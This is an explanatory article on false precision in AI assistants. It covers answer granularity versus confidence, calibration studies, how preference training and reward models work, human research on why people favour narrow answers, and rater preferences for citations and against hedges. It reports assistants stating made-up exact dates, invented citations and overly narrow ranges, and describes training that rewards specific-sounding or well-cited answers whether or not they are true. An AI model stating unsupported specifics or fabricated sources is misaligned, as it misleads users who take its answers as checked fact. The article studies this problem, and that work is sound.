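# User demand for specific answers and false precision in AI assistants

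## What false precision is and how assistants are trained

False precision means stating something in finer detail than the speaker's evidence supports. In a textbook numerical case, a driver reads 60 miles per hour off a dial, converts it, and reports 96.56064 kilometers per hour. The arithmetic is right, but the dial doesn't measure speed to a hundred-thousandth of a kilometer per hour. Verbal claims can also be falsely precise, as when a historian dates a letter to a particular Tuesday but the archive supports only the month.

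AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are prone to false precision. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. When asked for an exact date, figure, cause or source, the assistants often give one, whether or not the evidence supports it. This is partly because users tend to prefer more specific answers, and developers use those preferences in training. The demand for specific answers is older than AI. Weather forecasters have long faced public demand for a single figure, and many now run an ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions, to see how much the outcomes vary.

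### Grain, confidence and length

Suppose a user asks an assistant in what year a village built its mill. The model's evidence makes "the 1820s" 80% likely. The best single year is 1823, at 30%. The decade's nine other years share another 50%, and there is a 20% chance that the mill does not belong to the 1820s at all. The assistant could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Grain | Stated confidence | Chance that it is true |
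|---|---|---|---|
| "1823" | one year | full | 30% |
| "probably 1823" | one year | more likely than not | 30% |
| "the 1820s" | ten years | full | 80% |
| "a long time ago" | too coarse to check | full | close to 100% |
| "I don't know" | none | none | no claim to check |

Grain, which most researchers call granularity, is how fine or coarse an answer is. A finer answer is more informative, meaning it rules out more possibilities, whether or not it is true. If the mill could date from any year of the nineteenth century, "the 1820s" rules out 90 years and "1823" rules out 99. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) point out in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that people adjust their grain without much thought. A parent gives a child's full date of birth. Someone with a rough idea of a celebrity's age may give only the year or decade of birth, and someone who has never heard of the celebrity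 says so.

Stated confidence is a separate matter. "Probably 1823" contains a hedge, a word that marks doubt about a claim without changing its grain, and the answer is still too fine. It is also a poor hedge, since "probably" suggests better than even odds and the evidence gives 30%. "Possibly 1823" would be more honest, but it still leaves out the most useful thing in the evidence, which is that the decade is fairly secure. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, make the same point with Albert Einstein's birthday. A reader who sees "probably March 10, 1879" cannot tell whether the doubt attaches to the day, the month or the year. (Einstein was born on March 14, so here only the day is wrong.)

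"The 1820s" has no hedge and fits the evidence reasonably well, but it will still be wrong one time in five. There is no agreed figure for how likely a claim must be before someone may state it without a hedge. Ellinger and Groh used 80%. They drew 20 answers from a model to each question about a famous person's life and looked for the most specific value on which at least 16 agreed. That threshold seems fair for the date of a mill but would be far too lax for the dose of a drug, where a careful speaker would either make the claim coarser still or add a hedge to it.

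An answer can also be too coarse. If the evidence supports a particular decade, a vague answer like "a long time ago" is almost certainly true but nearly useless, because it omits the decade. Abstaining by saying "I don't know" also omits the decade, but does so openly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, lists calibrated uncertainty as part of honesty. It also treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people or avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

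Length is also distinct from grain. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) take the sentence "The skateboarder won the competition" and lengthen it by adding that the skateboarder set a new record. The longer sentence holds more information, but "the skateboarder" is as coarse as before. Replacing it with "Tony Hawk" would make the sentence finer without making it longer. In practice, length and grain are somewhat related. Ellinger and Groh had two annotators compare the grain of 200 pairs of answers, and found that word count alone predicted the final labels with an agreement of 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators initially agreed on only 68% of pairs, so grain is not always easy to see in free text, even for people looking for it.

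A single sentence can also mix well-supported and badly supported details. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a line from a biography that calls Amelia Earhart an American aviator born on July 24, 1897. A model's confidence might be high for the profession and the year but low for the day. The paper's real-world example is Google's Bard assistant, which in 2023 credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Telescopes had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier, so only the words "very first" made the claim false.

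Written guidance for assistants does not always distinguish grain from confidence. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). If the mill does date from 1823, then "1823" and "the 1820s" are both confident right answers, so they rank equally. Elsewhere, the Model Spec addresses grain, at least for numbers, by instructing assistants that are uncertain of a quantity to use round numbers and words like "about", and by allowing them to give a range. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, OpenAI, 2026).

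### The forms it takes in assistants

Exact dates are the clearest case of false precision. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Sometimes an assistant gives an exact date that is wrong even though the year is right. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 when Mark Bils was born, the sampled answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958, the correct year. Ellinger and Groh's results suggest that this is common, at least in small models. One model they tested, Ministral 3 3B, gave acceptable birth and death dates for famous people 38% of the time. When the researchers reduced every more specific date to just the year, the figure rose to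 75%.

The same applies to exact figures. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks how many species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the last ice age. The Model Spec marks "127 species" as a violation and accepts both "over 100" and "100-150".

A range can also be falsely precise if it is too narrow. An assistant that is "90% sure" the villagers built the mill between 1822 and 1824 sounds modest, but the evidence above supports only 80% confidence in the whole decade, so it cannot support 90% for three years within it.

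An invented citation contains several precise details, such as an author, a title, a year and often a page number. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but wrong answer. Invented citations can be hard to spot because they often combine real authors' names with fictitious titles, a pattern that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports from earlier work. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which the share of faulty citations ranged from 14% to 95%. Some invented citations appear in published papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three language-technology conferences, where the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in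 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

Named causes are harder to check, since there may be no record of them. For example, an assistant might see that someone slept five hours and write that exam stress kept them awake. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,922 such explanations of unusual days in college students' phone and wearable data. The models often described the change in behavior correctly but then blamed stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. Giving them more data did not reliably help. All three models were small, so the rate may differ in the leading assistants.

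Step-by-step timelines can contain false precision throughout a sequence of events. Local records might say only that the mill burned down one night in winter, while the assistant's timeline puts smoke at 9:40 and the roof falling in at 10:15. There is little evidence on this form of false precision. *NTS-CoT* (2026), a paper on generating timelines from news, found that 28.6% of model-written article summaries contained something that contradicted the article or was missing from it, but that figure covers unfaithful content of any kind and doesn't separate out overly precise times or dates.

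### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. Suppose it dates 100 old buildings, each with 80% confidence. It is calibrated if about 80 of the dates are right, overconfident if only 55 are, and underconfident if 95 are. A single building isn't enough to judge calibration. If the assistant dates a village mill to the 1820s with 80% confidence and the mill turns out to be from 1817, 80% could still have been the right confidence.

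Calibration does not determine how specific an answer should be. Suppose all 100 buildings are mills, each with evidence like that for the village mill. An assistant that names the most likely year each time, at 30% confidence, is calibrated if it is right about 30 times. An assistant that names the decade at 80% confidence is also calibrated if it is right about 80 times. But an assistant that states the year without qualification is still right only about 30 times, while its wording implies that it is right nearly 100 times. It could correct this by stating its lower confidence in the year, or by giving a range of dates wide enough to justify its confident wording.

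For ranges, the matching test is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. A calibrated model's 80% ranges should hold the result 80% of the time, which is the standard that *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) applies to forecasts of measured effects. Several tests have found models falling well short of their own stated levels:

- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, put 1,000 numerical forecasting questions to 11 models and asked for 90% ranges. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1% coverage when it could search news articles, and the worst reached 61.5%.
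- Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used rough estimation questions. Ranges that should have held the truth 99% of the time did so 65% of the time.
- In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), 24 models forecast quantities in a computer strategy game. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th-percentile forecast at most 25% of the time. At 150 turns ahead they did so 55.8% of the time.

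The last result is weaker evidence of overly narrow ranges than the other two, because a one-sided test cannot distinguish a range that is too narrow from one that sits too low. More encouragingly, Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same developer, and that every model gave wider ranges where its estimates were worse. The ranges therefore reflect some of the models' uncertainty, but understate it.

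A range from zero to infinity would always contain the answer to a question about population, so high coverage is not enough by itself. Proper scoring rules penalize a range for its width as well as for missing the answer. Under these formulas, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

### Training on preferences

A language model first learns from a large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pretraining alone will produce some plausible errors, even when the text is error-free, so later training cannot be the only source of false precision. To turn the model into an assistant, developers then train it on preferences, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

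First, human raters see a question with two answers and pick the one they think is better. If the answers are "1823" and "the 1820s", raters will rarely have the village records to check them against, so they must choose on some other basis. Their choices are called preference data. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model compares the answers.

Second, a reward model learns to predict those choices. This is a separate model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers commonly link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out in this form:

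P(A is preferred to B, given Q) = σ( r(Q, A) − r(Q, B) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here Q is the question, A and B are the two answers, and r is the reward model's score. The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, and the function σ converts that gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices raters made. If 73 out of 100 raters pick "1823" over "the 1820s", training should bring the score for "1823" to about one point above the score for "the 1820s".

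The formula doesn't include the date the villagers built the mill, so truth affects the score only to the extent that raters recognize and prefer it.

Third, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the assistant's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many questions, the assistant picks up whatever habits score well, including ones that no one wrote down as instructions. A related method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

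Kalai and colleagues note that preference training methods have reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Which answers the training pushes an assistant toward depends on what raters choose. If 73 of the 100 had picked "the 1820s", the same procedure would have pushed the assistant toward naming the decade.

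## Why people prefer the narrower answer

People sometimes prefer a precise answer to a coarser, correct one even when they know the precise answer is wrong. Raters can rarely check the answers they compare, but that may not be the only reason a precise wrong answer from an assistant can beat a coarse right one. Yaniv and Foster studied how people rank estimates of different widths in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In one case, described in their *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), they gave respondents two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them that the true number was 159. Although only the wider range contains 159, 90% of respondents preferred the narrower one.

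### The accuracy-informativeness trade-off

Yaniv and Foster explain this result as a trade-off. People want an answer to be both accurate and informative, but widening a range to make it more accurate makes it less informative. A forecaster predicting next year's inflation could say "5%", "4 to 6%" or "2 to 20%". The last is the most likely to be right, but it is little help to someone choosing a mortgage.

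In their model, accuracy is a matter of degree. A range that misses the truth can miss it narrowly or badly, and how badly depends on how much precision the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster measure this with the normalized error:

normalized error = (t − m) / g

Here t is the true value, g is the width of the range, and m is the speaker's best estimate, or the midpoint of the range if the speaker gives none. Suppose one person says that the United Nations had 120 to 140 members and another says 130 to 132. The true number was 159, so the midpoints, 130 and 131, are off by almost the same amount, 29 and 28. But the normalized error is 29/20, or about 1.5, for the wider range and 28/2, or 14, for the narrower one, because the second person claimed far more precision.

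Informativeness depends only on the width. Yaniv and Foster found that people judge it roughly by the logarithm of the width, so widening a range from 10 to 20 loses about as much as widening it from 100 to 200. The rankings in their 1995 studies fit a model that adds the two considerations together. A simple version gives each answer a penalty:

penalty = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

α measures how much the listener cares about informativeness, and the listener prefers the answer with the lower penalty. The penalty is 1.4 + 2.3α for "140 to 150" and 0.06 + 5.5α for "50 to 300", so the listener prefers the narrower range whenever α is above about 0.4. By the same formula, the listener would prefer "130 to 132" to "120 to 140" only if α were above about 5.4. A listener with an α of 1 would choose the narrower range in the first pair and the wider range in the second, so valuing informativeness doesn't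 always mean preferring the narrowest answer.

### Speakers choose narrow answers too

If listeners value informative answers, speakers have a reason to give them. In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. They asked one group for ranges that were 95% likely to contain the right answer, but the ranges contained it only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, and even the best participant would have needed ranges 5 times as wide.

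Very wide ranges look absurd. Yaniv and Foster imagine someone who estimates the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million. Making that range five times as wide gives 80 to 380 million, and making it 17 times as wide gives an upper limit of 740 million and a lower limit below zero. When the researchers ran the exercise in class, students often called such estimates worthless.

Another group answered the same questions as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. For each question they chose from a set of scales, which for a historical date ran from the whole period down to a single year. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time, or 46% excluding answers that covered the whole scale. The group asked to be 95% sure gave ranges that were not significantly wider.

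The participants allowed for how little they knew. If the conversational group had always used the finest scale, they would have been right only 5% of the time. Instead they moved to coarser scales when they were less sure, and were right between 37% and 56% of the time on every scale except the one that was certain to include the answer. In all three groups, people who gave wider ranges on a question also tended to be further from the truth. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an everyday range as a sign of how large the error is likely to be. Someone who names a decade is usually within about two decades of the right date and is rarely off by a century.

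The need to be informative can override incentives. Yaniv and Foster cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), who described a person and asked participants to predict, for example, whether that person was in the physics department or in the natural sciences. Anyone in the physics department is also in the natural sciences, so the broader answer is at least as likely. Participants often chose the narrower one anyway, including in a study where the broader one had the higher expected payoff.

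A competing explanation is that people are overconfident and sincerely believe their narrow ranges are wide enough. That is probably part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. In an essay on overly narrow ranges, the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern describe a study that asked people for ten 90% ranges and then asked how many of the ten were right. The average answer was six, but people who believed in their ranges would have said nine.

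### What people do when they know too little

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, directly tested whether people give answers they themselves consider too doubtful. Goldsmith and two colleagues had earlier proposed that a speaker gives the most precise answer that passes a minimum level of confidence. A speaker with a minimum of 80% would consider the exact year, then a five-year span, then a decade, and stop at the first that seemed at least 80% likely to be right. (Ellinger and Groh later used much the same rule to choose how precise a language model's answers should be.) When the earlier experiments offered people only two levels of precision, this rule matched about 90% of their choices.

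The rule fails when someone knows very little. Asked when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, a person with no idea would have to say something like "sometime between 1880 and 1970", and people don't talk that way. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a minimum level of informativeness. In their two-criterion model, a speaker who knows enough gives the most precise answer that meets the minimums for both confidence and informativeness. When a speaker knows too little, no answer meets both, because any range wide enough to be safe is too wide to be informative. They predicted that such speakers would often choose an informative answer over one they were confident in.

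The widest range people will accept depends on the question and on who is asking. In a preliminary test, Israeli judges accepted a 30-year range for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as president but rejected a 30-year range for David Ben-Gurion's immigration to what is now Israel, which every Israeli high school student learns about. A range of 15 seemed reasonable for the number of countries in Africa, but not for John F. Kennedy's age when he died.

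In the main experiment, 24 psychology students answered 40 questions with numerical answers, half of them moderately hard and half very hard. They could give an exact figure or a range, and were told to be as helpful to a friend as their knowledge allowed. After each answer, they rated the chance that it was right. Because they could make any range as wide as they liked, they could have been equally sure of every answer. The researchers estimated each student's minimum confidence by finding the rating at which answers suddenly became common, and the average was 69%. They then repeated the experiment with 24 new students, who could also respond "don't know".

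| | Very hard, had to answer | Very hard, could say "don't know" | Moderately hard, had to answer | Moderately hard, could say "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" responses | n/a | 45% | n/a | 30% |
| Average confidence in the answers given | 60% | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 37% | 39% | 63% | 65% |
| Share below the student's own minimum | 45% | 20% | 27% | 15% |

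When the students had to answer, they fell below their own minimum on 45% of the very hard questions and 27% of the moderately hard ones. Another way of estimating the minimum gave higher rates, 56% and 35%, but the same pattern. Overconfidence also contributed a lot. The students' accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on the very hard questions than on the moderately hard ones, but their confidence was only 11 points lower, so they seem to have noticed less than half of the drop in accuracy.

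Two further experiments ruled out other explanations. One tested whether students had felt free to give doubtful answers because they could attach a low confidence rating to them. A new group, who gave no ratings, chose ranges of about the same width. The other experiment tested whether something besides difficulty explained the results for the very hard questions. It used only very hard questions, and students first read short texts that contained the answers to half of them. Students fell below their minimum on 25% of the questions whose answers they had seen and 45% of the others.

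Students who could answer "don't know" did so on more than a third of the questions, although they could have given a safe but useless range like "0 to 10 million" instead. This option considerably reduced the number of wrong answers. On the very hard questions, students who had to answer were wrong about 63% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who could decline. But nearly all of that improvement came from giving fewer answers, and the answers they did give were hardly more accurate than those of students who had to answer.

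Some of those answers still fell below the students' own minimums. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that people are reluctant to admit ignorance too often, since a person who says "I don't know" to every question seems unhelpful. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which minimum people are more reluctant to give up. Some students may have compromised by giving answers that were a little too doubtful and a little too coarse.

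### Delayed feedback and competition

Yaniv and Foster suggest that speakers give up confidence first because a listener can tell how informative an answer is as soon as they hear it, but usually learns whether it is accurate later, if at all. The error term in the penalty formula above contains the true value, which someone asking a question does not normally know. Until they find it out, they can judge only the width. The villager who asks when the mill was built sees at once that "1823" is an exact answer, but may never come across the record that proves it wrong.

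Ackerman and Goldsmith add that people generally give less weight to later rewards and penalties, so a speaker has good reason to take the credit for being precise now and risk embarrassment later. Plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, but most of the feedback people get in life is patchy, late and biased. Timing adds to a preference that people already have, but it cannot explain the United Nations result, because those respondents had the true number in front of them.

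Competition between speakers adds to this preference. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which some participants sold advice to others. *Convince with Confidence*, on the blog Neuroscience Marketing, quotes a *New Scientist* account of one such market. Buyers earned money by correctly guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers. The advisers gave the percentage chance that a person's weight fell in each range. In an example from the psychologist Dan Ariely, an adviser might give a 70% chance that the person weighed 170 to 179 pounds and spread the rest over other ranges. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser favored.

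The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers made their answers more precise with each round. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When each buyer had only one adviser and chose whether to buy, the answers did not grow more precise over the rounds.

Radzevick and Moore found that advisers were overconfident whether they sold alone or against others, and that overconfidence helped them sell in both cases, but that competition made them more overconfident. The same happened when some advisers were better than others. This is probably because a lone adviser only has to be better than no advice. A buyer who is unsure of someone's weight may well pay for a forecast that divides the probability among three weight ranges. With four advisers, that forecast has to compete with one that puts 70%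 on a single range, and the buyer can't tell which adviser is more honest. An adviser who loses sales this way can win them back by claiming more certainty. Preference data is similar, since raters see answers side by side and pick one.

### The case for specific guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue in *Good Guesses* that specific guesses are often rational. Their main example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU). "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, even though it is probably wrong. "Not Yale" is more likely to be true, at 62%, but it would be a strange guess.

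Dorst and Mandelkern propose that a good guess is one that maximizes this quantity:

expected answer-value = P(p) × J^Q(p)

P(p) is the probability that the guess p is true. Q(p) is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its Q is 3/4, and "Yale or Harvard" has a Q of 1/2. J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser values informativeness. A false guess is worth nothing, and a true one is worth more the more it rules out. When J is 1, only probability counts, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. As J rises, the best guess gets narrower:

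| Guess | Chance that it is true | Value if J = 2 | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale | 38% | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |

"Yale" becomes the best guess once J passes 10.25. "Harvard" is not the best guess at any J, because it rules out exactly as many schools as "Yale" and is less likely to be true. This fits how people guess. They will give an improbable answer to be informative, but they don't choose it over a likelier answer that is equally specific.

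In their essay on narrow ranges, Dorst and Mandelkern apply the same idea to experiments like Yaniv and Foster's. They argue that people asked for a 90% range respond as they would to an everyday question, with a guess that balances accuracy and informativeness. They simulated speakers with perfectly calibrated beliefs who chose ranges this way, and the ranges were too narrow once J reached 3 or 4. They also say that a properly cautious range would often be useless in ordinary life. For example, a guest who expects to arrive for dinner at "5:30ish" would have to say "between 5 and 8".

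Dorst and Mandelkern also cite a study that asked participants for ranges they were 80% sure contained the truth. The ranges contained it 39% of the time when participants gave a whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a narrow range is more informative than a wide one, but a lower limit of 60 million is no more informative than one of 50 million, so asking for the limits separately removes the reason to narrow the range. The result is good evidence that informativeness matters, but the remaining 23-point gap between 57% and 80% looks like ordinary overconfidence.

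One reader of the essay objected that participants who understand what a 90% range is, and would earn more by giving a true one, are still making a mistake if they give a narrower one. Dorst replied that most studies don't reward honest ranges. If researchers paid people for getting exactly nine ranges in ten right, the best strategy would be to give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong, but proper scoring rules would avoid that problem. Dorst also replied, more persuasively, that a habit that works well in conversation may not be worth switching off for the small sums offered in an experiment.

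The formula excuses less false precision than it might seem to. In the village mill example, "1823" has a probability of 30%, "the 1820s" has a probability of 80%, and any year of the nineteenth century is possible. The exact year has the higher expected answer-value only if J is above about 54,000. Values of J are hard to compare across questions with different numbers of possible answers, and Dorst and Mandelkern set no upper limit on J. Still, the exact year adds so little information to the decade, and is so much less likely to be true, that only someone who valued informativeness extremely highly would choose it.

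It also matters whether the listener knows the answer is a guess. Someone who asks where Latif will probably end up expects that the answer may be wrong, but a person who asks for the date of a mill and hears "1823" with no qualification may assume the speaker looked it up.

*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025) offers a newer account that doesn't involve a trade-off between truth and informativeness. It treats a guess as a compressed summary of everything the speaker thinks might happen. "Some country will win the World Cup" is certainly true but doesn't show which countries the speaker favors, which would explain why people dislike it. In four experiments, models based on this idea accurately predicted both the guesses people made and how others interpreted them. On this view too, a good answer should reflect how widely the speaker's beliefs are spread.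 "The 1820s" does this reasonably well, but "1823" does not.

### When people welcome uncertainty

A preference for narrower answers doesn't imply a dislike of uncertain advice as such. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) describes 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or said that one result was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, most participants were inclined to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to a summary in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The exception was "probably", which participants disliked when an otherwise confident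 adviser added it.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested how adding a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true value, affects people's use of an adviser's numerical estimate. In all but one of their studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to use the adviser's forecast instead of their own when it included an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

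These results can be reconciled with the United Nations question, where "50 to 300" gave respondents almost no useful information. An interval around an estimate adds to what the listener knows without taking the estimate away, and a numerical probability is also informative. "Not sure" only tells the listener that the adviser has doubts, not what they are or how large. People seem to dislike advice that gives them less useful information, and a speaker can often express uncertainty without making the advice less useful.

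The advice market is harder to reconcile, because buyers there favored the more confident advisers even though all the advice came as probabilities. One difference is that those buyers chose before seeing the advice, so confidence was nearly all they had to judge by, at least until they had seen who got earlier rounds wrong.

How people judge confidence also depends on the audience. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who scored low took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who scored high tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless a forecaster could reasonably be certain. They found this with financial advice, product performance and sports results.

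They also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could even lower their average confidence and gain credibility, as long as they were clearly surer of some predictions than of others.

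## What human raters and reward models favour

The experiments above mostly concern human speakers and advisers, but developers train assistants on people's choices between two answers from AI models. Researchers have searched several large collections of these choices for the features people favour, and citations are among the most closely studied. Like an exact date, a citation makes an answer look well supported, but a reader who doesn't open the source can't tell whether it is.

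### Citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on assistants that can search the web. Visitors to their website typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and voted for the answer they preferred. They cast about 12,600 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025.

The researchers then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry formula, which also links reward models' scores to raters' choices. Each feature gets a coefficient, which is how much one unit of that feature adds to an answer's score. If the coefficient is 0.29, an answer that is one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal should win about 57% of the time.

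Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on loosely related subjects. Others followed a claim that went slightly further than the page did, which is a form of false precision.

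These results are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some way that the researchers didn't measure. An experiment makes it more likely that the citations themselves have an effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, and made some of the citations random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Since people chose whether to check, checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already distrusted the answers may have been more likely to check.

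Scientists seem to be harder to impress. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar website for questions about scientific literature and gathered more than 20,000 votes. They began with 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. The coefficients differ considerably between the two sites:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
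|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that voters preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. When an answer's lead in variety grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. With the same increase in the number of citations, its chance fell by 3.5 points. The effects were in the same direction but larger, at +11.7 and −6.5 points, in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection judged by annotators with doctoral-level expertise. These annotators also penalized answers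 by about 10 points when in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

Hou and colleagues found that the number of citations had a negative effect, while Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient in much the same votes. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues held variety constant. If two answers draw on equally varied sources, the one with more citations is mostly citing the same sources again, which adds clutter but no support.

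The most obvious possible reason the scientists were more discerning than Search Arena's users is expertise. Someone who asks about their own field may already know the cited papers and notice when one doesn't fit. The difference in tasks may also matter. People who ask about scientific literature usually care about the sources themselves, but only about a fifth of the prompts on Search Arena were simple requests for facts. Many of the rest asked for recommendations, explanations or creative writing, where a poor citation may matter less.

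Voters' ability to check sources may also matter. The voters in both collections that Hou and colleagues studied had access to the cited sources. Search Arena's users could presumably follow links too, but reading a long web page takes more effort than voting, especially on an unfamiliar subject. Some of the gap may also come from how citations were counted. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so contradictions could account for part of the negative coefficient. Neither site varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from the votes which matters most. A developer who collects votes from the general public would probably get results closer to Search Arena's.

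Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four such judges, which could not open the sources. On the SciArena pairs, the judges favored varied sources more strongly than people did. When an answer's lead in source variety grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 5 to 8 points, depending on the judge, compared with 1.8 points when people judged. On the ResearchQA pairs, the judges did not penalize mismatched citations as strongly as people did.

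The researchers then corrupted the reference lists without changing the answers. Wrong years and scrambled titles made all four judges less likely to prefer an answer, by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles pointed to the wrong pages, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant for just two judges. A wrong year in the past lowered preference more than a year in the future, even though a paper from the future is impossible. The judges responded to the changes, but they don't seem to have checked whether the references could be real. Earlier work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references sway both human and model judges.

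### Hedges and instructions

A citation can make an answer look better supported than it is. Raters seem to mark answers down for hedging, which admits weak support. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four early preference datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones.

Raters didn't favor displays of certainty either. Phrases like "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Raters chose plain statements 9% more often than emphatic ones and hedged statements 9% less often than plain ones, so they seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked confidence.

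The differences are small, and hedged answers may have lost partly because they were worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty, so raters would have had some reason to distrust hedged answers.

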